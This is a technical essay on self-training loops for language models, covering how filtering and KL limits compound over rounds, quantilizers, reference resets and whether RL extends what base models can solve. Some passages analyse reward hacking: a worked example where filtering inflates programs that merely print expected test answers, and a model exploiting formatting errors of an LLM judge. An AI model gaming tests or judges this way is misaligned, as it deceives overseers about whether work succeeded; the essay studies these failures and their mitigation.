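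Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then measured how much it had forgotten on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the old and new models, KL(old ‖ new), measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the science questions, training on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as training went on, moved the model less for the same accuracy than training on another model's correct answers. Self-training therefore changes a model relatively little for a given gain in accuracy, at least when the samples are fresh.

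When a model fits the filtered data imperfectly, later rounds can move it further. In the baker's table, the new model was right half the time, so a second pass through the same filter could add another ln 2. More training would fix that case, but some models cannot represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman built a small example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a filter that accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one. The best fit to the filtered data raises its pass rate only from 35% to 39%. When Dymetman trained the same model directly for reward, with a weak KL penalty, it ended up writing 0, 0, 0 more than 99% of the time. This model can reliably make the ends match only by copying the previous token. The filter accepts nine sequences equally, so the model's limitations determined which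 one it favored.

Sampling noise moves a model even if it fits its data perfectly. Suppose a model has two equally good ways of setting out a subtraction and uses each half the time. A sample of ten will split exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time. If the model trains on a sample that splits six to four, it will use the first layout 60% of the time, and the next sample will be drawn at that rate. Neither layout has an advantage on average, but the mix tends to become less even. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that when models repeatedly train on their own samples, expected entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls even if the average update is zero. Extra training on the same sample cannot bring back a solution that the sample missed.

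Truncated sampling also acts as a filter, though developers may not think of it as one. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With p = 0.95, it discards at most 5% of the probability at each position, which moves the model by at most 0.051 nats. Over a 1,000-token solution, the limit is 51 nats. Later rounds can drop more tokens, because the cut-off depends on the current model. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.62, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.04 and p is 0.9, the first round drops the fourth token. After retraining, the first two add up to 0.92, so the second round drops the third.

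In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how much sampling settings can improve a model without any check of correctness. Their models wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using altered temperatures and truncation, and then trained on those solutions. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The researchers attribute the gain to truncation removing stray tokens where the code allows only one continuation, while leaving several options where the program could go several ways.

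They then raised the sampling temperature to 2 and removed truncation. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, yet the model trained on them still reached 48.1%. Exact retraining can hardly explain that score, because a model that reproduced those samples perfectly would be the old model at a higher temperature, and the old model never exceeded 43.5% at any temperature the researchers tried. Imperfect fitting and generalisation between prompts probably explain much of the improvement.

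### What an average can hide

Researchers usually report one divergence for the whole model, averaged over prompts. Beirami and colleagues define it this way, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same average in the penalty meant to keep a model near its starting point. The average can be small even when the model changes a lot on one prompt. If a model's outputs pass the filter 99% of the time on 999 prompts and 0.1% of the time on one more, exact filtering gives an average divergence of 0.017 nats. On the last prompt, the divergence is 6.9 nats, and every output that passes becomes a thousand times as probable.

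A filter also changes the frequency of any behaviour that is correlated with passing. If the old model shows a behaviour with probability b, outputs with that behaviour pass at rate c, and the overall acceptance rate is a, the new probability is b·c/a. On a single prompt this can't exceed b/a, so with an acceptance rate of 0.9 no behaviour becomes more than about 11% more common. Hard prompts have lower acceptance rates, so the increase can be much larger.

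One round of filtering can change a model greatly on a few tasks while the average divergence stays small. Suppose that on 1% of a set of programming tasks, the model writes an honest solution that passes the tests only once in 1,000 tries. Equally often, it writes a program that just prints the expected answers, which always passes. The acceptance rate on these tasks is then about 0.002, and half of the accepted programs are cheating attempts. One round of exact retraining raises the cheating rate on these tasks from 0.1% to 50%. If the acceptance rate on the other 99% of tasks is 0.99, the average divergence over the whole set is 0.07 nats, which is less than if the filter rejected one output in ten on every task.

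## Whether a limit on each round limits the whole

A cautious developer might accept a new model only if it lies within a fixed distance of the previous one. Whether this rule also keeps the twentieth model near the base model depends on how distance is measured. Per-round limits on total variation add up, and limits on density ratios multiply, but limiting the KL divergence in each round does not in general limit the divergence from the base model.

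### Total variation

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from p₀ to p₂ is at most the distance from p₀ to p₁ plus the distance from p₁ to p₂. If no round moves the model by more than ε, then K rounds move it by at most Kε. With a limit of 0.01 per round, no behaviour's probability can rise by more than 10 percentage points in ten rounds. This bound cannot be improved in general, because a loop that favours the same behaviour every round can reach it. After a hundred rounds, the bound no longer limits the model, because Kε has reached 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

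A limit in percentage points also works better for common behaviours than for rare ones. If the base model does something once in a million outputs, a single round can raise the rate to 1%, about ten thousand times the original rate, without exceeding a limit of one percentage point.

### Density ratios and quantilizers

The ratio between the probabilities that the final model and the base model give an output is the product of the ratios for each round, so a cap of C per round becomes a cap of C^K over K rounds. A tenfold cap on each of six rounds allows a millionfold rise. A harmful output that the base model writes once in a million attempts could then become the only thing the final model writes.

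This worst case occurs only if the harmful output passes the filter every time and the filter becomes stricter each round, so that it keeps rejecting nine tenths of what the latest model writes. But to guarantee that no output becomes more than ten times as probable over twenty rounds, a developer has to limit the rise in each round to a factor of 1.12. A pass/fail filter stays within that limit only if it rejects no more than 11% of the outputs on any prompt.

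Safety researchers have proposed a density-ratio cap as a safeguard in its own right. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduced Jessica Taylor's alternative to such a maximiser, the *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human trader might take, ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This is a pass/fail filter with an acceptance rate of q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable. The expected harm from side effects is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution. The main attraction of the idea is that the developer doesn't need to know what the side effects are.

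Retraining weakens a quantilizer's limit on expected cost. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and then quantilizes the new model by the same ranking. The result draws from the top hundredth of the original distribution. After six rounds, it draws from the top millionth. If human traders would cause a $10 billion crash with one action in a million, their expected cost per action is $10,000. One round of quantilizing can raise it to at most $100,000, but six rounds can raise it to the full $10 billion, even though each model is a quantilizer relative to the one before it.

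Ratios also multiply when a single quantilizer acts repeatedly. Suppose a crash takes six trades in a row, and a person would make each one independently one time in ten. A person would then cause the crash once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer that chooses each trade separately with q = 0.1 could cause it every time. Quantilizing over whole plans instead of single trades would restore the tenfold cap.

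### KL divergence

KL divergence over two rounds splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p₂ ‖ p₀) = KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) + Σ p₂(x) ln [p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

The second part averages the first round's log ratios under p₂ instead of p₁. If the first round made a rare output a hundred times as probable, this hardly affected that round's divergence, because the output was still rare. Once the second round has made the output common, its first-round log ratio gets much more weight in the average.

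The objectionable behaviour rises from one output in 10,000 to one in 100 at a divergence of 0.036 nats. If every round is limited to 0.036 nats and raises the behaviour's frequency as much as that limit allows, the frequency goes from 0.01% to 1%, 4.7%, 11%, 21%, 32%, 45% and 58%. The divergences of the seven rounds sum to 0.25 nats, but the last model's divergence from the base model is 4.7 nats.

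Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give a counterexample from the study of causal models. Their model predicts the temperature of a room with two air conditioners. A first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and a second removes the influence of the other. For one combination of settings, the divergences for the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39 nats, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, well above the sum of 0.61. The chance that the temperature is above the lowest value falls from 39% in the original model to about 1% in the final one (the paper prints 0.01%, which doesn't match its formulas). Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when both steps are arbitrarily small. Their own theory uses a different measure, which gives errors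 of 0.20 and 0.22 for the two steps and a combined error of 0.37, less than their sum.

Gaussian distributions, the familiar bell curves, behave better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, proved that two small steps of ε each can add up to no more than about 8ε. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact maximum, which for small steps is

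ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂)

or 4ε for two equal steps. Larger steps can do worse than this. By the exact formula of Xiao and colleagues, two steps of half a nat each can total 3.3 nats.

The factor of four is easiest to see when each round shifts the mean. Suppose the quality scores of a model's outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each round raises the mean by 0.2. The divergence between two such curves is half the square of the difference in their means, so each round's scores diverge from the previous round's by 0.02 nats. After ten rounds, the mean has risen by 2 and the divergence from the original scores is 2 nats, ten times the sum of the steps. The share of scores more than 3 above the original mean has risen from 0.13% to 16%. In general, K equal shifts of ε nats each give a total divergence of K²ε, so two rounds give 4ε.

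The direction of the shifts matters as much as their size. If the shifts are all at right angles to each other, the total is only Kε, and if they alternate between two opposite directions, it stays near zero. A self-training loop that applies the same standard every round pushes the model in much the same direction each time, so its total is closer to the worst case.

A limit on KL divergence per round still has some value, because it implies a limit on total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of ε nats allows a total variation of at most √(ε/2), and the total variation across several rounds is at most the sum of the variations in each. Ten rounds of 0.0002 nats therefore cannot change the probability of any behaviour by more than 10 percentage points. With the limit of 0.036 nats, the bound passes 1 in the eighth round and no longer rules out any change.

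### Two loops in full

With exact retraining, the change in each round and the total change can both be calculated for the two graded selection rules. In best-of-4, an output that outranks a share u of the base model's outputs outranks a share u⁴ of the model's outputs after one round, u¹⁶ after two and u¹⁰²⁴ after five. Five rounds therefore have the same effect as drawing 1,024 outputs from the base model and keeping the best.

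| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Sum of the steps (nats) | KL divergence from p₀ (nats) | Total variation from p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 0.92 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 0.99 |

Each round after the first adds almost ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the distance from the base model, although the new model is only 0.64 nats from the one before it. After the first round, the median output ranks in the top 16% of what the base model would write. After the fifth, it ranks in about the top 1 in 1,500. Repetition also reduces the sampling needed to get this far. Five rounds take 20 draws for each output the developer keeps, while selecting directly from the base model takes 1,024.

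Reward weighting compounds in a different way. Shu and colleagues prove that K exact rounds at temperature β give the same distribution as one round at temperature β/K:

p_K(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(K·r(y)/β)

If β = 1 and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, each round multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. The results below are for a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time.

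| Rounds | Success rate | Sum of the steps (nats) | KL divergence from p₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.49 | 4.56 |

No single round moves the model by more than 0.13 nats. The change in each round grows until the fifth round and then shrinks. A developer who looked only at these changes might conclude that the model had hardly moved.

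Best-of-4 keeps moving the model away from the base model as long as some outputs rank above others. The reward-weighted loop levels off at a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, because it never changes the proportions among the correct solutions. No solution becomes more than a hundred times as probable as it was under the base model, however many rounds the loop runs.

### What limits the whole loop

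In the reward-weighted loop, an unchanging right-or-wrong test can itself limit the overall change. If retraining is exact and no hints are used, the one-round cap on the density ratio holds for any number of rounds. The cap is 1/a, where a is the base model's acceptance rate, so it is loosest on the hardest prompts, where a is smallest.

A more dependable method is to measure every new model against the base model and reject it if the distance exceeds a fixed limit, however many rounds have passed. The developer can easily estimate this distance by sampling outputs from the new model, computing their probabilities under both models and averaging the log ratio. The result holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and a limit on an average gives poor protection against rare outputs becoming much more likely. A limit of 1 nat on a prompt allows a one-in-a-million output to rise to more than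 9%. Capping every output's probability at ten times its base-model value would hold the same output to one in 100,000, but a developer cannot check that cap by averaging over samples, since the outputs that matter may never appear among them.

Limits on each round can also limit the total change if they shrink fast enough. If the total variation limit is 0.01 in the first round and halves every round after that, the model never moves more than 0.02 from the base model. With density ratios, the developer has to keep the product of the caps small. With KL limits, the sum of their square roots has to stay small, and keeping the sum of the limits small is not enough. For example, if each round shifts the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 by 0.2 divided by the number of the round, the divergences per round add up to less than 0.04 nats over any number of rounds, but the mean still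 rises without limit, though very slowly.

A KL penalty is weaker than a budget. It subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so the model keeps moving as long as the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model that does better than its reference on the penalised objective can be at most 1/β nats away, since the gain in reward is at most 1. For β = 1 that is a real restriction. For β = 0.0001, a value from the training run described below, it is 10,000 nats. (That run also rescaled its rewards, so the figure indicates only the order of magnitude.)

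Restarting from the base model's weights each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, does not by itself limit the distance, because the latest model still generates the data. In the fifth round of best-of-4, a base model that fits the data exactly moves 5.93 nats at once. A loop that continues from the latest weights would move only 0.64 nats in that round and reach the same distribution. Restarting limits the distance only if the developer also limits training enough that the model cannot fit data far from its starting point.

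### Moving the reference

Some developers change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA researchers used about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The training objective included a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. As training went on, the penalty sometimes came to dominate the objective, and the updates became smaller. The researchers therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, which they call a hard reset. They did this mainly when validation scores had fallen or stopped improving.

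The training consisted of eight successive runs. When the researchers extended the first run, scores on Codeforces, a set of competition programming problems, dropped sharply. They instead reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and validation scores improved again. By the end, the model's average scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on the puzzles came simply from correct formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

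These results show that training can keep improving a model after a reset, but they do not isolate the effect of the new reference model. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and between runs the researchers variously added data, penalised answers that failed to end, changed the number of samples per problem and raised the limit on response length. The Codeforces comparison is the least confounded, but even there either the new reference model or the cleared optimiser state could explain the recovery.

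The measured divergence is zero by definition after a reset, so a graph of the KL penalty shows how far the model has moved since the last reset, not its distance from the original model. The original model in this case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, so it was already some distance from human demonstrations before the first reset.

If training reached the exact optimum before each reset, the process would match the reward-weighted loop, and K resets would divide the effective temperature by roughly K. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

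### Why a fixed reference can stall

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for resets in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They analyse REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. It samples answers and makes each one more probable in proportion to its reward. They prove that this training can take exponentially long even if the base model often gives the best answer, and that a KL penalty of any strength towards the base model does not prevent this.

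The cause is what they call *coverage collapse*. In their setting, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and without a penalty one update changes that score in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.5, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.65. The best answer's score then rises by 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 units and the second-best answer's by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The second-best answer's score rises faster only because that answer was already more common. In unfavourable cases, the second-best answer can push the best answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Further progress then depends on an answer that has become too rare to influence the updates much.

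Suppose the goal is to train a model to within ε of the highest reward. For any ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so a handful of samples would probably find it. During training, that answer's probability nevertheless falls to roughly e^(−1/√ε), and the number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially in 1/√ε. The proof assumes exact updates and a single prompt, so neither noise nor interference between prompts causes the drop. The penalty fails to prevent it because the model can reach the goal only if the penalty is weak, of the order of ε, and a penalty that weak starts to pull the model back only after the best answer's probability is close to zero.

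With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round. Each new model stays close to the previous one, where improvement is easy, and the next round starts from there. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its exact target, the sequence converges to the highest reward. On most prompts, every model in the sequence gives the best answer at least half as often as the base model did. On the problem that REINFORCE can't practically solve, one such method needs a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/ε³. For ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, that is 10¹² updates, compared with e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, for REINFORCE.

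The theorem shows only that this can happen, using an example that Huang and colleagues constructed for the purpose. Their full guarantees for resets apply to a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features, and they treat each answer as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens. In practice, developers commonly make only one to four updates per batch of samples, and many leave out the penalty. Still, Huang and colleagues point out that the training methods for DeepSeek's models and for the Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, resemble the version with resets. These developers adopted moving references before the theorem was available to justify them.

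### Staying close and improving

Some conflict between staying close to the base model and improving on it is mathematically unavoidable. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, raising the rate to 99% requires moving at least 4.5 nats on that problem, whatever the training method. A limit of 1 nat allows a success rate of at most 36%, 2 nats allow 58%, and 3 nats allow 77%. If the base model already solves a problem half the time, 0.69 nats is enough for perfect success. The conflict is therefore greatest on the tasks where self-training could improve the model most.

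Resets do not have to make this conflict worse. For a given divergence from the base model, reward weighting gives the highest possible average reward. Exact training with resets passes through these same reward-weighted distributions in turn, and the developer can stop when the divergence from the base model reaches the budget. On the problem with a 1% initial success rate, a budget of 2.1 nats would end the loop after five rounds, at a 60% success rate. A moving reference could therefore allow easy local steps while a separate check against the base model limited the total divergence. Huang and colleagues show that using one weak penalty for both purposes is harmful. The combination still has to be tested in a large model, where the steps are only approximate and it may not work as well.

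A limit on distance also applies equally to rare correct solutions and rare harmful outputs. Under a tenfold cap, neither can become more than ten times as frequent as it was originally, which on a hard problem may still leave the correct solution very rare. Only the filter separates the two. With a perfect filter, a large distance would do little harm, because the model would keep the base model's proportions among acceptable outputs. If the filter is flawed, the limit has to be tight enough to restrict the harmful outputs it accepts, and this restricts good solutions to the same degree.

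Much of the case for staying close to the starting model is that the filter becomes less reliable as the trained model moves away, since developers often fit the reward model to outputs from the base model or something near it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to protect the reward's accuracy directly. They argue that when a model exploits errors in its reward, it has often found a narrow peak, where a small change in the answer makes a large difference to the score, as with a wrong answer that a judge accepts because of its formatting. Their method penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the model towards flatter regions, and does not penalise distance from the starting point.

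Ackermann and colleagues found that penalising the gradient worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments, which included summaries and mathematics. In one experiment, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with a larger language model as the judge. The gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge, and the true success rate collapsed. This did not happen when they penalised the gradient. Reference resets also led to flatter regions where the reward was more accurate, which suggests that resets may sometimes reduce the exploitation of reward errors even as they let the model move further from where it started.

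The conflict is partly avoidable if the purpose of staying close is to keep the reward accurate, though the evidence for this is still limited. The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens, and Ackermann and colleagues do not show that their method avoids broad, flat regions where the reward is wrong. If the purpose is to keep the model similar to people, the method cannot replace a limit on distance, because a model can settle in a flat region far from anything a person would write.

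## Whether the loop reaches solutions the base model could not

Filtering and reweighting can make an output far more common, but they cannot produce one to which the base model gave zero probability. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a weight and divides it by the average weight, so a probability of zero stays zero. This holds for any number of rounds, provided each retrained model matches the reweighted distribution exactly.

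A language model gives every text some probability, including any proof short enough to write down and garbled versions of it. Asking whether the base model could ever produce a solution therefore settles very little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The useful comparison is between the effective supports of the base and trained models, meaning the solutions each is likely to produce within a stated number of samples.

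### A solution of a hundred steps

Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of writing the whole solution correctly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each correct step is only 1.1 times as probable as before, but the whole correct solution is almost 13,800 times as probable. The trained model's divergence from the base model is 0.07 nats per step and 7.1 nats in total.

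Whether the trained model can do something the base model could not depends on how many samples each is allowed. The base model has a 93% chance of producing a correct solution in 100,000 samples, but less than a 3% chance in 1,000. The trained model would almost certainly produce one within ten. Users usually ask for one answer, and training has made a correct solution common in a single attempt, where the base model practically never produced one.

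Finding no correct solution in a large sample also doesn't prove that the base model can't produce one. If n independent samples contain no success, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below roughly 3/n, a standard bound given in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). For 8,192 samples, that is about one in 2,700. The base model in the example succeeds once in 38,000 attempts, so it would have no successes in 8,192 samples about 80% of the time.

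### Evidence that training stays within the base model's reach

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, their base models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had produced the trained versions, mostly using GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem from each model. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

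The base models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. Longer training did not widen the range of problems a model could solve. On held-out competition problems, 450 training steps raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%.

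Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without working, and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six included at least one soundly reasoned solution. The trained model had at least one such solution for four out of six problems. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the samples are very small.

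Yue and colleagues also conclude that the base model's distribution already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths, but their evidence for this is weaker. They sampled 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems from the trained model and found that these had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that it assigned their tokens fairly high probability on average. But a single improbable step hardly affects this average, even if the solution depends on it. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The base model could therefore assign high probability to the rest of the solution and still almost never generate it.

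Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question for most models, and sorted the questions by whether each model solved them at least once. The results below are for the final version of the NVIDIA model whose reference resets the previous section described.

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
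| Neither | 793 |

In all six comparisons of language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, losses outnumbered gains, and newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it within that budget, so almost half the time only one of them will solve it. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot easily account for 48 gains against 175 losses.

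These are counts of questions, so a question counts as preserved even if the trained model has lost nine of ten ways to solve it. Also, in five of the six comparisons, the starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, so the reference included anything that R1 had gained from its own reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions raised its pass@k well above the base model's at every budget. A loop run on a large model can therefore help a small model solve problems it could not solve before, whether or not the large model itself gains new solutions.

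Exact reweighting explains why gains are rare, but not why losses occur. With a right-or-wrong test, it multiplies the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall for any k. The losses must come from what the idealisation leaves out, such as sampling noise, parameters shared between problems, and the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues analysed. Better training might avoid them. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same dataset. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

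### What a score of zero meant

The best-known claim of expansion comes from *ProRL* (2025), by the developers of the same NVIDIA model. According to Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, *ProRL* reported that the trained model solved problems on which the starting model failed at every sampling budget tried. These included graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours, of sizes that did not occur in training. Strozzi argues that zero scores at small sampling budgets usually reflect too few samples.

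Wu and colleagues retested both models with larger budgets on puzzles that the NVIDIA researchers had identified as hard for the starting model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Larger budget | Starting model, larger budget | Trained model, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
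| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| One-dimensional patterns | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Counting animals' legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

The starting model solved none of the dice problems in four attempts, 2% in eight and all of them in 8,192, so its initial score of zero reflected too few samples. The same is largely true of graph colouring with 20 points, though the trained model needed only eight attempts to solve every problem. On the pattern and planning puzzles, the trained model kept a clear lead at the largest budget tested, so the effective support grew, at least up to that budget.

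Some of the starting model's zero scores came from formatting errors, because it often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, as *Scaling Up RL* notes. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and accepted boxed answers, fractions in a different notation and untidy lists, so their scores for the starting model are higher than a strict test would give.

A model can also fail to solve a problem in any sample because of the sampling settings. Both Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95. If a solution needs a token that this setting discards, no number of samples will produce that solution, even though the model gives it some probability. Neither comparison shows how many problems went unsolved for this reason.

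The figures at the largest budgets are also a little rough. Doubling the number of attempts can at best square the expected share of unsolved problems. On graph colouring with 20 points, the starting model left 59% unsolved after 1,024 attempts, so at least 35% should remain after 2,048, but the reported figure is 24%. A small set of test problems might explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the exact budget at which one curve meets another.

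### Arithmetic on longer numbers

A clearer case of expansion comes from a much smaller model. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a 14-million-parameter model from scratch on two million correct sums, with numbers of up to 16 digits written in reverse order. In each round they gave the model 50,000 new sums with numbers one digit longer than before, took its most probable answers, and trained it on those answers, right or wrong, along with the earlier data. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the only answers it had seen for numbers longer than 16 digits were its own.

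The loop had no filter, so its acceptance rate a was 1, and the formula for exact filtering, ln(1/a), predicts no movement. The model moved anyway, because it generalised. Training on 17-digit sums improved its answers to 18-digit sums, which it had not yet trained on.

Harder tasks, such as addition with digits in the usual order, needed a filter. Without one, the loop broke down within ten rounds. Wrong answers tended to be too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, a model that had started with sums of up to 10 digits was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

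For multiplication, the model wrote out its intermediate results and started with numbers of up to five digits. Moving directly to six-digit by six-digit products worked poorly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Without filtering, the loop still reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-by-six products after seven rounds. They then trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed on it. On five-by-six products, this agreement filter raised the share of correct answers in the training data from 31% to 93.3%. Combining it with the length filter gave nearly perfect nine-by-nine multiplication by round 31. A faster schedule reached ten-by-ten in 19 rounds, but choosing which sizes to add depended on test results, which a developer without the correct answers would not have.

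It's unclear whether the initial model could ever have produced a correct 100-digit sum, because Lee and colleagues scored only the most probable answer to each problem and did not measure pass@k. A model that got each digit right 90% of the time would get the whole sum right about 3 times in 100,000. The initial model was probably much worse, since models in these experiments tended to drop digits near the end of sums longer than those they had trained on, and it would not have succeeded in any realistic number of attempts. People can add numbers of this length, and they supplied the method, the notation and the order of difficulty. The loop applied their method to longer sums.

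### How rare solutions become common

When a prompt's acceptance rate is very low, the loop cannot raise it by training on that prompt alone. If a solution has a probability of one in a billion and a developer draws 1,000 samples per round, the solution will take about a million rounds to appear once. Its probability has to rise before the model produces it, and only training on other prompts can raise it.

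Training on short problems can bring long ones within reach. A base model that gets 90% of its steps right solves 35% of 10-step problems, which provides plenty of training data. Every step is correct in the solutions that pass. If training on them makes the model more reliable at the same steps wherever they occur, 100-step problems come within reach before the model has solved any. The developer can then add 100-step problems to the prompt set and repeat the process with longer ones. This works only if the steps transfer to longer problems, as they evidently did in the addition experiments.

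A verifier that looks only at the final answer doesn't identify the good steps, so it is not obvious that training on its verdicts will reinforce them. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that already has every skill it needs and must learn which one to use at each step. Whether training makes a choice more likely depends on what they call the *task-advantage ratio*:

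P(success, given this choice) / P(success, given any other choice)

Training on successful solutions makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If a wrong step halves the chance of eventual success, the ratio for the right step is 2, however long the solution is. Barzilai and colleagues prove that with an advantage of fixed size at every step, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. Without that advantage, the number can grow exponentially.

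Their example of the bad case is a parity problem. The model reads a row of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, and must multiply a hidden subset of them, deciding at each position whether to include the number. After one wrong decision, the answer is right only half the time, and further wrong decisions don't lower that chance. A right decision therefore helps only if all the others are right too. For a model that begins by deciding at random, the ratio exceeds 1 by about one part in 500,000, which is far too little to learn from. Most school mathematics is easier to learn this way, because getting one more step right usually improves the chance of a right answer.

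The squared-length result counts updates on successful solutions and assumes that the developer keeps sampling until the model succeeds. In the 100-step example, each success takes about 38,000 attempts. A favourable ratio makes training efficient once there are successes to train on, but getting them still requires easier problems or a better starting model.

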